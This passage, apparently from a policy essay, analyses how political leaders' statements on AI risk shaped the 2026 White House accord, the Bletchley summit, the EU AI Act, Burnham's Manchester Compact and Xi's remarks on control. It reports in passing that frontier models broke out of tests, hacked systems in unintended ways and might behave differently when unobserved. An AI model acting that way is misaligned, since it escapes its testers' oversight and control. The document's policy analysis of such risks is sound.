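On 29 September, two weeks after these remarks, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

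1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody has fixed the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
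4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of the above and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks manage risk in much the same way. The traders' own managers apply limits, a separate risk department checks on those managers, auditors check on both, and a committee of the board reads the reports. Banks also have supervisors who can fine or close them. The accord has no equivalent and creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

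Newsweek's commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), scoffed that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with American boardrooms. A more practical objection is that a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with the one in its charter. The accord could still have some indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely tells the public or its investors that it has certain controls may face a claim of deception under existing law. A false statement would be riskier for Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares. But such a claim would punish the company only for misdescribing its controls, without obliging it to have good ones.

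The first layer deserves more attention than it received. Trump's order of 2 June dealt almost entirely with people misusing AI. But the accord mentions alignment by name, and its sentence about unintended hacking describes what the companies' own models had done over the summer. Fifteen days after calling the concern a conspiracy, Trump published the accord, which calls for companies to watch for a version of it.

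The accord also took up part of Amodei's first step. He later wrote that it "advocated similar steps across the industry", but this overstates the similarity, because an auditor who checks controls from time to time sees much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord omits his second step, governing the pace of AI. His third step made a little progress outside the accord. Amodei praises the White House for agreeing with China in September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far from a joint limit on AI, but two governments need some such channel if either is to believe the other's account of an accident.

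Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, records two different reactions to the accord. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, as if the matter were settled.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and asked Congress to put the new term into law (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) warned readers in *AISN #83* that the accord's title refers to AI in general. The new term could make a debate in Congress more confusing. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, by which he means systems far beyond today's, but a voter used to the government's term could think he wants to ban chatbots.

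### "That's just not gonna happen"

After the White House meeting, Vance complained of "a lot of doomerism", according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He said many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet, with terminators seizing the nuclear weapons and robots killing people. "And that's just not gonna happen," he said, and then repeated it. He gave no argument for this claim in the lengthy remarks IANS quotes.

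In May 2025, Douthat had asked Vance about AI getting out of control in some way short of Skynet, and Vance had said he did not know. Now Vance brought up Skynet himself and dismissed it. The two answers do not strictly conflict, because someone can rule out robot armies and still be unsure about a lesser loss of control. But by mentioning only the movie scenario, he avoided the one Douthat had asked about, and the summer's incidents were much closer to Douthat's.

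He thought people might build AI tools carelessly, neglecting their responsibility to make products that work and do not hurt anyone. He called cyberattacks the most obvious harmful use so far and said some models had a remarkable ability to help hackers. He saw better defence as the answer and said vulnerable companies were well placed to develop it. He also argued for trying competition and existing product liability law, which lets injured customers sue manufacturers, before "a massive new regulatory regime". If they failed, he said, the government could build from there.

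Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, describes the speech as praise for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance still left open the possibility of regulation, as he had in Paris. He said that careful and deliberate regulations can make people safer without preventing innovation.

This speech best explains how officials could dismiss the risk of AI takeover and still act on AI safety. Vance treated takeover as fiction and faulty AI as a manufacturing problem. Anyone who shares his view can ask a company to monitor alignment for the same reason they would ask a carmaker to check its brakes, without believing that AI has plans of its own. A researcher who fears loss of control can read the accord's language on models that hack "in unintended ways" as a first safeguard, while an official who finds that fear ridiculous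 can read it as quality control.

A practical advantage of the approach is that people who disagree about extinction can still agree that a model should not access a stranger's computer without permission. But the manufacturing analogy also limits how much anyone will do. Product liability works after someone has been hurt, and it assumes that the injured person can find who was responsible, prove the fault and collect damages. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, but it is little use against a failure whose damages could far exceed what the developer can pay. Competition can improve products that customers can judge for themselves, but customers cannot easily see whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Competition is also one reason companies hurry, according to Amodei and Coxon.

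Vance also attributed the hacking danger to human hackers. No outside criminal was involved in the summer's incidents, in which the models had gone somewhere their testers did not expect. He did not mention this in the remarks IANS reports, although it is mentioned in the accord he was praising.

### Why the White House acted

One explanation is that the White House's statements determined what the accord contains. Trump and Vance rejected slowing down and new regulation, and the accord includes neither. Altman and Musk supported pacing frontier AI development on 12 September, but the accord that OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September omits it. The timing and Vance's own account of the policy are consistent with this explanation.

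But the remedy was already narrow, as the voluntary order of June shows, so the September statements are better described as defending an existing position than as setting a new one. The White House was under much more pressure by then, because a model had broken out of a test and the heads of rival companies had publicly agreed to slow down. Without the president's posts, the second step of Amodei's plan would at least have been up for discussion. This is about as much influence over alternatives as Kingdon's interviews suggest a president has. He could remove an option, but the remaining ones came from others. The outside evaluator, for instance, was in Amodei's essay before it was in the accord.

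Alternatively, the public may have forced the White House to respond, whatever its leaders said about conspiracies. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Coxon's posts had reached a very large audience. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Newsweek was reporting a national backlash over data centres that left candidates facing an unfamiliar issue. Vance came close to confirming that public pressure mattered when he said that Trump wanted the administration to respond to Americans' concerns without letting fear drive policy. Zuckerberg also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

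The election explains the timing of the accord better than the president's statements do. A president who thinks a problem is a hoax has no need of an accord about it unless he has to care about people who disagree. The election explains the content less well, because worried voters and angry neighbours of data centres did not ask for independent board committees. The companies also had their own reasons to want something signed, since two of them were preparing to sell shares and all of them faced questions about the summer. And the White House did not forget the accord after November, as it could have if it had been thinking only of the election.

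The most pessimistic account is that the accord took the place of a stronger law. Basu writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation as Washington's response" to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Sacks's reaction suggests that some people in the president's circle considered the subject closed and saw the accord as a substitute for a law rather than a first step towards one.

However, there is little sign that a law was on its way in September for the accord to replace. Republicans controlled both houses, Trump had rejected the premise, and there was no chance he would sign a bill to ban superintelligence. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to do so. The accord also did not satisfy everyone. Two weeks later, Hiscott and Hendrycks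 reported on the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

Public pressure seems to have caused the accord, with some help from the companies, and the leaders' statements seem to have kept it voluntary. It won't be clear until 2027 whether the accord will prevent a law. Congress could treat it as a draft and add penalties, or members could cite it as a reason to leave the companies alone. Which of these happens in committee would help test the third account. Testimony from the negotiators would also help, particularly about when they began. If officials were already working on the accord in August, neither Coxon nor Amodei prompted it, though they may have sped it up.

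### Deadlines and Congress

The accord as signed left it to the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards. On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The list of companies matched the accord's, except that it named SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which Musk runs.

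The dates let outsiders tell whether a company has done what it promised, which is an improvement on most voluntary pledges. Their order is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what they will check. That may only reflect how long hiring takes, but a company could also pick an auditor it expects to be lenient and then help write a weak standard. It will be easier to tell which has happened once the standards are out and it is clear whether the auditors may publish their findings.

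Congress has not yet passed a general law on AI safety. The proposals run from Sanders's pause and ban to a much milder bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately before Politico published the draft on 16 October. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because it was "not precise enough".

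*Media Monitor* cites another Newsweek report that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus on AI legislation in Congress. A consensus based on competition would not necessarily support slowing AI development, and could just as well produce a law on chip exports or a subsidy for power plants.

The politics stream changed again when Democrats won the midterms, which gives them control of both houses from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Parekh describes the choice ahead as between a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, and a ceiling, which would stop them. Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings on AI whenever they like. Trump will still be able to veto bills, and an override takes two thirds of each house, so the new majority is more certain to open an agenda window than a decision window.

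### Amodei's November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing the frontier, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government would have the power to block risky training. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

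Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He had accused Anthropic of almost the same thing in October 2025, before the company had made most of these proposals, so his objection evidently does not depend on their details. Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative *National Review* that the proposals had also met with a chilly reception from others outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

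The charge deserves an answer because rules do sometimes favor large or leading companies. A large company can afford audits and risk assessments that would put a small one out of business. Limiting the pace of development can also favor the leader. If every developer must wait 90 days after each major model, their order stays the same, and Karpf thought that Anthropic was ahead.

The effect of the limit depends heavily on how it is written. If it applies only to the most capable models, the leading company has to wait while competitors with models below the threshold catch up. Anthropic would then be asking Congress to make it give up part of its lead. The plan seems closer to this version, since it concerns models much stronger than earlier ones, but so far it is only an outline and the limit could still be written differently.

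Amodei had mostly answered Sacks in the essay itself, before Sacks commented on it. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it is already taking first steps towards following the rules he proposes. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on making AI more capable. These delays set Anthropic back, and a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have no reason to accept them first. But they are modest, and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. This supports Amodei's claim that companies need a common rule, because one careful company can hardly slow the field by itself.

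Sacks would have a better case if he based it on the leaked bill. When a company drafts a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws, it looks a lot like regulatory capture, whatever the company's motives. But Sacks has wanted to override state AI laws since at least June 2025, so it would be awkward for him to attack Anthropic over the bill. The accord, which Sacks praised, is open to the same suspicion because it lets six of the richest companies in the industry meet to set their own standards.

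People who think AI is very dangerous had different complaints. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei opens with how well AI could turn out if everyone does their job, and that he asserts this more than he argues for it. If Mowshowitz is right, the plan could be sincere and free of regulatory capture but still too weak.

### Vance at Samford University

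Around 1 December, during this dispute, Vance gave a speech on inequality and AI at Samford University in Alabama. Inequality was a newer subject for him than cyberattacks or chatbots, though his concern about AI's effect on work had been growing since the Rome interview.

Some observers plausibly take remarks like these as preparation for a 2028 presidential campaign. Vance needs support from both technology investors, who helped make his career and mostly want fewer rules, and populist conservatives, many of whom distrust technology companies and fought the moratorium on state laws. A politician in that position has good reason to call AI takeover a fantasy, scold careless companies, praise voluntary audits and talk about people AI may leave behind. None of this requires him to choose between the two groups, and far more voters care about inequality than about misalignment.

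This reading is weak because it would fit almost anything he said. It also leaves out how steady some of his views have been. In February 2025 he distrusted companies that ask for regulation, and that May he was worried about cybersecurity, when the election was more than three years away. His concern about inequality might likewise be both sincere and convenient. A position that went against his interests would be better evidence of what he believes. He could back a binding audit requirement that his donors oppose, or say publicly that the president was wrong to call the danger a hoax. He did neither in the statements he made between September and the start of December.

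## How leaders outside Washington turned statements into summits and institutions

As vice president, Vance could praise or scold AI companies, but he could not set up an agency or introduce a bill. A British prime minister can create a government body, call a summit and, with a majority in the House of Commons, usually get a law passed. Leaders with such powers often use speeches on AI risk to announce decisions their office has already made. It is therefore more useful to compare what they did with what they had the power to do, and to see how much of it lasted under their successors, than to ask whether the speeches caused those decisions.

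### Sunak and the Bletchley Park summit

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society in London (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He described himself as "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, but raised the possibility of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence (Heale, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, 2023). According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), he said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That wording came from a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed in May. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

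Six days later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They committed to talks and research, but the declaration placed no obligations on companies.

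On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The British government's summary, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is not on the list. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* described the result as a deal to vet companies' models before release, and reported an agreement to convene a global panel of experts modelled on the United Nations' climate panel.

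Sunak used the speech to announce an AI Safety Institute, which would examine and test new kinds of AI. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had already given £100 million, UKAuthority reported. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to keep investing for the rest of the decade and named the United States and Singapore as testing partners.

Sunak had set up the taskforce in April 2023 and announced the summit in June, so his October speech came late in the process. In March his government had published a white paper that favoured light regulation by existing bodies and hardly dealt with loss of control. The release of GPT-4 that month and researchers' warnings in the spring probably did the most to turn the government's attention to such risks, as they did in other capitals. Other leaders heard the same warnings, but Sunak was the one who set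 up a testing body and invited the Chinese government to discuss the risks. A different prime minister might well have left AI to a junior minister.

### What outlasted Sunak

Sunak lost office in July 2024, eight months after the summit. The expert panel continued after he left, and its work became the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and which first appeared in full in January 2025. The summits also continued, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, although France called its summit an "Action" summit and India called its an "Impact" summit.

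The institute also survived. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The announcement came three days after Vance's speech in Paris and may have been a concession to Washington, although a change of name and remit takes longer than three days to prepare. The institute kept working on loss of control under its new name.

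The agreement on testing was weaker than it sounded. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). More than two years later, another committee described the same weakness. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) notes that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model, disclosure of an incident, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

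A law could fix this, and Labour promised one in its 2024 manifesto, with binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a large majority. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled", with the parliamentary session almost over and no sign of a policy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). There was still no bill at the start of December.

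The lack of a binding law is better evidence of leaders' priorities in Britain than it would be in the United States. A president who can't get a law passed can blame Congress, but a prime minister with a big majority and control of the parliamentary timetable has mostly chosen not to introduce one. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. They could create the institute without a vote and without offending anyone important, but a binding law would at least have caused offence.

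### Harris and the meaning of "existential"

While delegates were meeting at Bletchley on 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She agreed that AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks on a new scale, threats that people call existential because they could endanger humanity. But she said that threats already causing harm also "feel existential" to many people. She gave the example of an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and about a father whom the police wrongly jail because of biased facial recognition.

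A speech like this can redirect a policy window, because the definition of a problem largely determines which proposals seem to address it. If "existential" means extinction, officials will look for people who can test whether a model helps with weapons or shows signs of resisting correction. If the word also covers the man with no insurance, they will also need audits for bias, a right of appeal, and rules for the agencies and insurers that use the software. Civil rights groups and officials already had proposals of the second kind, many of which the White House had published in 2022 as a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Harris gave these existing proposals a claim to the attention that people worried about extinction had attracted.

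However, Harris also used the speech to announce an American AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, along with draft rules on how federal agencies use AI. President Biden had signed an executive order covering both kinds of harm two days earlier, so her speech mostly explained existing policy. The rules for agencies became final in March 2024, and agencies had until December to add safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced the rules in April 2025 but kept the testing institute under another name. The remedies for present harms were therefore replaced first, the opposite of what one would expect if Harris had permanently shifted policy attention to those harms.

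Defenders of the move argue that present harms have identifiable victims who can testify before a committee, and that regulators know roughly what to do about them. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* complained that Sunak was concentrating on speculative catastrophes at the expense of harm AI was already doing. A House of Lords committee later called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. But the committee wanted more attention for near-term security threats such as cyberattacks, a somewhat different priority from Harris's.

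The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more theoretical reason to doubt the case for catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which mentions Sunak's summit as an example of policymakers' interest in extinction, examines the common argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps with most goals. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but he writes that money is useful to him too and he would still not rob a bank, because he cares about other things. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want so much power, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the leading arguments fail to show this, and that the level of political concern calls for stronger arguments.

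Thorstad's criticism of one particular argument is a good one, but governments can have other reasons to act. As far as anyone knows, the models that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 were not trying to disempower humanity, but officials still had good reason to want tests for breakouts. Thorstad also relies partly on asking a chatbot whether it would do something terrible, which is weaker evidence than what a model does when it has the chance.

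The main criticism of Harris's wording is that it removes a useful distinction between present harms and existential risk. An audit that finds bias in an insurer's algorithm would not detect a model that behaves well only during testing. If "existential" covers both dangers, a government can deal with the easier one and claim to have dealt with existential risk. Losing health insurance can ruin or end a life, and the person it happens to may reasonably not care what philosophers call it. But Harris could have argued for her remedies just as strongly, though less memorably, by saying that the present harms were serious and that governments should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

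*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes British legislators as still torn between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing the harm AI does now.

### Von der Leyen's warnings and the EU's law

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the same sentence about extinction six weeks before Sunak, in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She has more control over legislation than a vice president but less than a prime minister. Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, but the Parliament and the member states' governments have to pass them.

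The main decisions on the EU's AI Act came before von der Leyen's warning. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of large general-purpose models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes, but they failed, and negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. Von der Leyen's speech may have made it a little more awkward to drop the duties, but members of the Parliament had their own reasons to insist on them, and ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore. In the same speech she called for an expert panel like the one on climate change. Sunak proposed one too, and one came out of the Bletchley summit, but others had been suggesting the idea for months.

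The Act does deal with loss of control. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, includes loss of control among the risks they should assess. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them in August 2026. So the EU got the kind of binding rule that Britain promised, but mostly through a bill that was already in progress when the EU's leader started talking about extinction.

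On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. In November, researchers asked her to retract the statement, objecting that the Commission's evidence included predictions by AI executives with products to sell.

Their request for better evidence was fair, but the forecast has proved more accurate than they expected. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that by November 2026 AI agents were writing code, running experiments and, in some projects, testing their own research ideas, while people still set the priorities.

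At a conference about the EU budget, von der Leyen used her claim that human-level AI was a year away to argue for more flexible spending. In July the Commission proposed a large fund for European competitiveness. The same forecast could equally have supported a call for emergency safety measures, but she used it to ask for more money so that Europe would not fall behind.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses. The rules had been due in August 2026 and would apply as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The following spring, the Parliament and the member states supported a delay. Companies had complained about the cost of the rules, the technical standards were late, and the American government disliked European regulation in general.

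The postponed rules cover uses such as hiring, lending and policing, which can cause the kind of harm Harris had described. The duties that bear on extinction, those on the most capable models, were not delayed, so the postponement does not prove that von der Leyen's warning meant nothing.

### Burnham's change of priorities

Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026. Shortly before, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe had tried to find out what Burnham would do about AI, and concluded that Burnham and his team did not see it as a priority in itself (Manthorpe, *Andy Burnham's AI Question*). Four months after taking office, Burnham was promising to put AI at the top of the agenda for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

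Events seem to have changed Burnham's mind. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Breese lists reports of American companies' AI agents conducting cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global standards for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Despite their disagreement, Burnham also announced a British–American partnership on AI and defence (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

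That same week, Finland and Norway launched a declaration that AI should stay under human control. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*). Britain had not signed by 22 September (Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, 2026). Burnham may have deliberately said less in September because he thought he could not broker a deal with Washington after signing a text it disliked.

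He said more on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes him as saying, "Humans must always retain control over AI systems." He warned that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement, and called this a dangerous tipping point.

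Burnham took the warning from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, which the government then published (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that this remained highly uncertain. Burnham read both points to the committee, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute adds in its primer that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

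Sunak's most lasting achievement may therefore be setting up a body that could alarm a later prime minister of another party. Officials whose job was to test the models told Burnham what they thought and how sure they were. He did not have to rely on a newspaper column, a film or a company's chief executive, though he did speak to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend. Baumgartner and Jones's theory would predict something like this.

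### The Manchester Compact, and the missing British bill

Burnham proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" with four principles: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

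The committee may matter because a Cabinet committee's decisions bind the whole government. A prime minister who chairs one can therefore settle a dispute between a department that wants AI investment and another that fears a cyberattack. The committee's papers are confidential, so outsiders will have to judge it by what the government does. The government says its latest Budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though it did not say how much was for testing.

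When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for a bill. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan had also claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer told Breese that this claim was overstated. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not ban frontier models.

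Britain has a reasonable case for putting international principles first. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most advanced models, outside the reach of British law. Britain also needs those models, partly to find flaws in its own software. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A strict British law might increase the delays without making any model safer.

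But the timetable is hard to reconcile with Burnham's warning, because the G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027 and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. The G20 also works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or reduce it to generalities. Britain could pass its own laws while it pursues the compact. *Guardrails for growth*, which the MPs published twelve days before Burnham's appearance, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to inspect a model or halt its deployment, and recommends domestic laws alongside an international convention. The MPs call Britain's G20 presidency a "window of opportunity". If Britain had passed a law by the time of the summit, other governments could at least copy its text.

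In October the government proposed an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy and water. Smith writes that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier just because an energy company uses its model. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers.

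Officials described their purpose more modestly, as understanding how AI causes cyber incidents and preventing a repeat. Later regulations would set out the details after consultation (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The bill was nearly through Parliament by 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). Burnham conceded that the bill would not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and it would presumably not cover a model that no essential British service uses.

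Even so, the closest Britain came to binding rules for AI developers was a measure that ministers added late to a bill about water plants and data centres, six weeks before the prime minister's big statement. They were going to pass the bill anyway, and they kept saying that an AI bill could wait.

### What Xi has said about control

Xi Jinping has more control over his government than any of these leaders, and he has talked about controlling AI for years. On 18 October 2023, eight days before Sunak's speech, he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which humans should always keep control of AI. In November 2024 he and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response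 systems to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable".

He has also used speeches on AI to criticise American policy. In his keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", according to the notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Chinese officials commonly use that phrase about restrictions such as American limits on chip sales.

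In Chinese policy, "controllable" can mean that people are able to correct or stop an AI system, but officials also use it for a supply chain that foreigners cannot cut off. In the same April 2025 speech, Xi called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software, by which he meant Chinese chips. The government also censors the internet, so it has an interest in controlling what chatbots tell people. Foreigners who read the word in translation can easily conclude that Xi expressed more worry about misalignment than he did.

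Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has published an annotated version of one of Xi's AI speeches. According to the podcast's summary of his explanation, such a speech matters because it gives everyone below Xi "something to cite". A researcher applying for money to test models for dangerous behaviour can quote Xi on unprecedented risks. An official drafting a safety standard can present it as carrying out Xi's instructions, and a colleague who thinks the standard is a waste of time has to be careful about saying so.

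A leader's words can have this permission effect anywhere, but it is stronger in China, where a career depends on the party and open disagreement with Xi is dangerous. The effect can also help people with opposing aims, because Xi nearly always pairs safety with development. A ministry that wants more data centres can cite the same speech as a researcher who wants tests. The speech makes both proposals respectable, and budgets and personal influence then decide between them.

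Chinese officials have done some of what the speeches call for. In 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, and that September a standards body issued a revised safety framework that covers loss of control. But the first version, from 2024, also discussed loss of control, months before Xi addressed the Politburo. Chinese specialists were already working on the problem, so Xi's statements more likely protected and expanded their work than started it.

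### Do such statements show that China would pause?

Vance told Douthat in 2025 that an American pause might leave the United States at the mercy of Chinese AI. Many Americans go further and claim that China would never slow down, whatever the United States did. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, calls this "plain wrong". He spent two weeks in China in 2026 and reported a real culture of AI safety there, with research and regulation similar in many ways to the West's. Nobody he met described AI as a race. He also takes China's habit of publishing its research and giving its models away as a sign of goodwill.

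Labenz's account is useful evidence against the idea that the Chinese do not care about safety. It is weaker evidence of what their government would do in a crisis, because it rests on two weeks of conversations with unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to make a good impression on an American visitor. The free models are also an ambiguous gesture. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, lists China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, among the dangers because nobody can recall them after release.

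Xi's statements have a similar limit. When he calls for human control of AI, he shows that the subject is acceptable in Beijing, so a Chinese negotiator could discuss it without risk. He does not say in any of the statements described here that China would halt development if the United States did. He also has a motive for sounding cooperative, because he would like Washington to relax its chip controls, and a country that is behind gains more than the country ahead from a general slowdown that lets it catch up.

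Political scientists commonly use James Fearon's 1997 argument that a government can make a signal believable by sinking costs, which means accepting a loss immediately, or by tying its hands, so that it would suffer later if it broke its word. An insincere leader would lose a lot by doing either. A speech in favour of human control involves very little immediate loss. It ties a leader's hands somewhat in a democracy, where Burnham's opponents can quote his words at the next election, and less in China, where Xi's opponents cannot. Stronger signals would include delaying a powerful model, letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, or agreeing not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability.

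Chinese officials can judge Washington by public statements in the same way. An official who wanted to know whether the United States would honour a joint pause could read that Trump had called the danger a hoax on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi was due in Washington. He could also read Amodei's proposal to slow down, which kept the export controls in place. He could reasonably conclude that the Americans would never pause, and advise his own government to keep going. Each side can then cite the other's statements as a reason to ignore its own experts.

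Statements can still help at the start, because officials on both sides need a sign that talks are worth the political risk. Xi's visit came with the first dedicated American–Chinese talks on AI, which Bessent led. How each government uses the new incident hotline after an embarrassing accident will be better evidence than either president's statements.

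## What leaders' statements do to public opinion and party divisions

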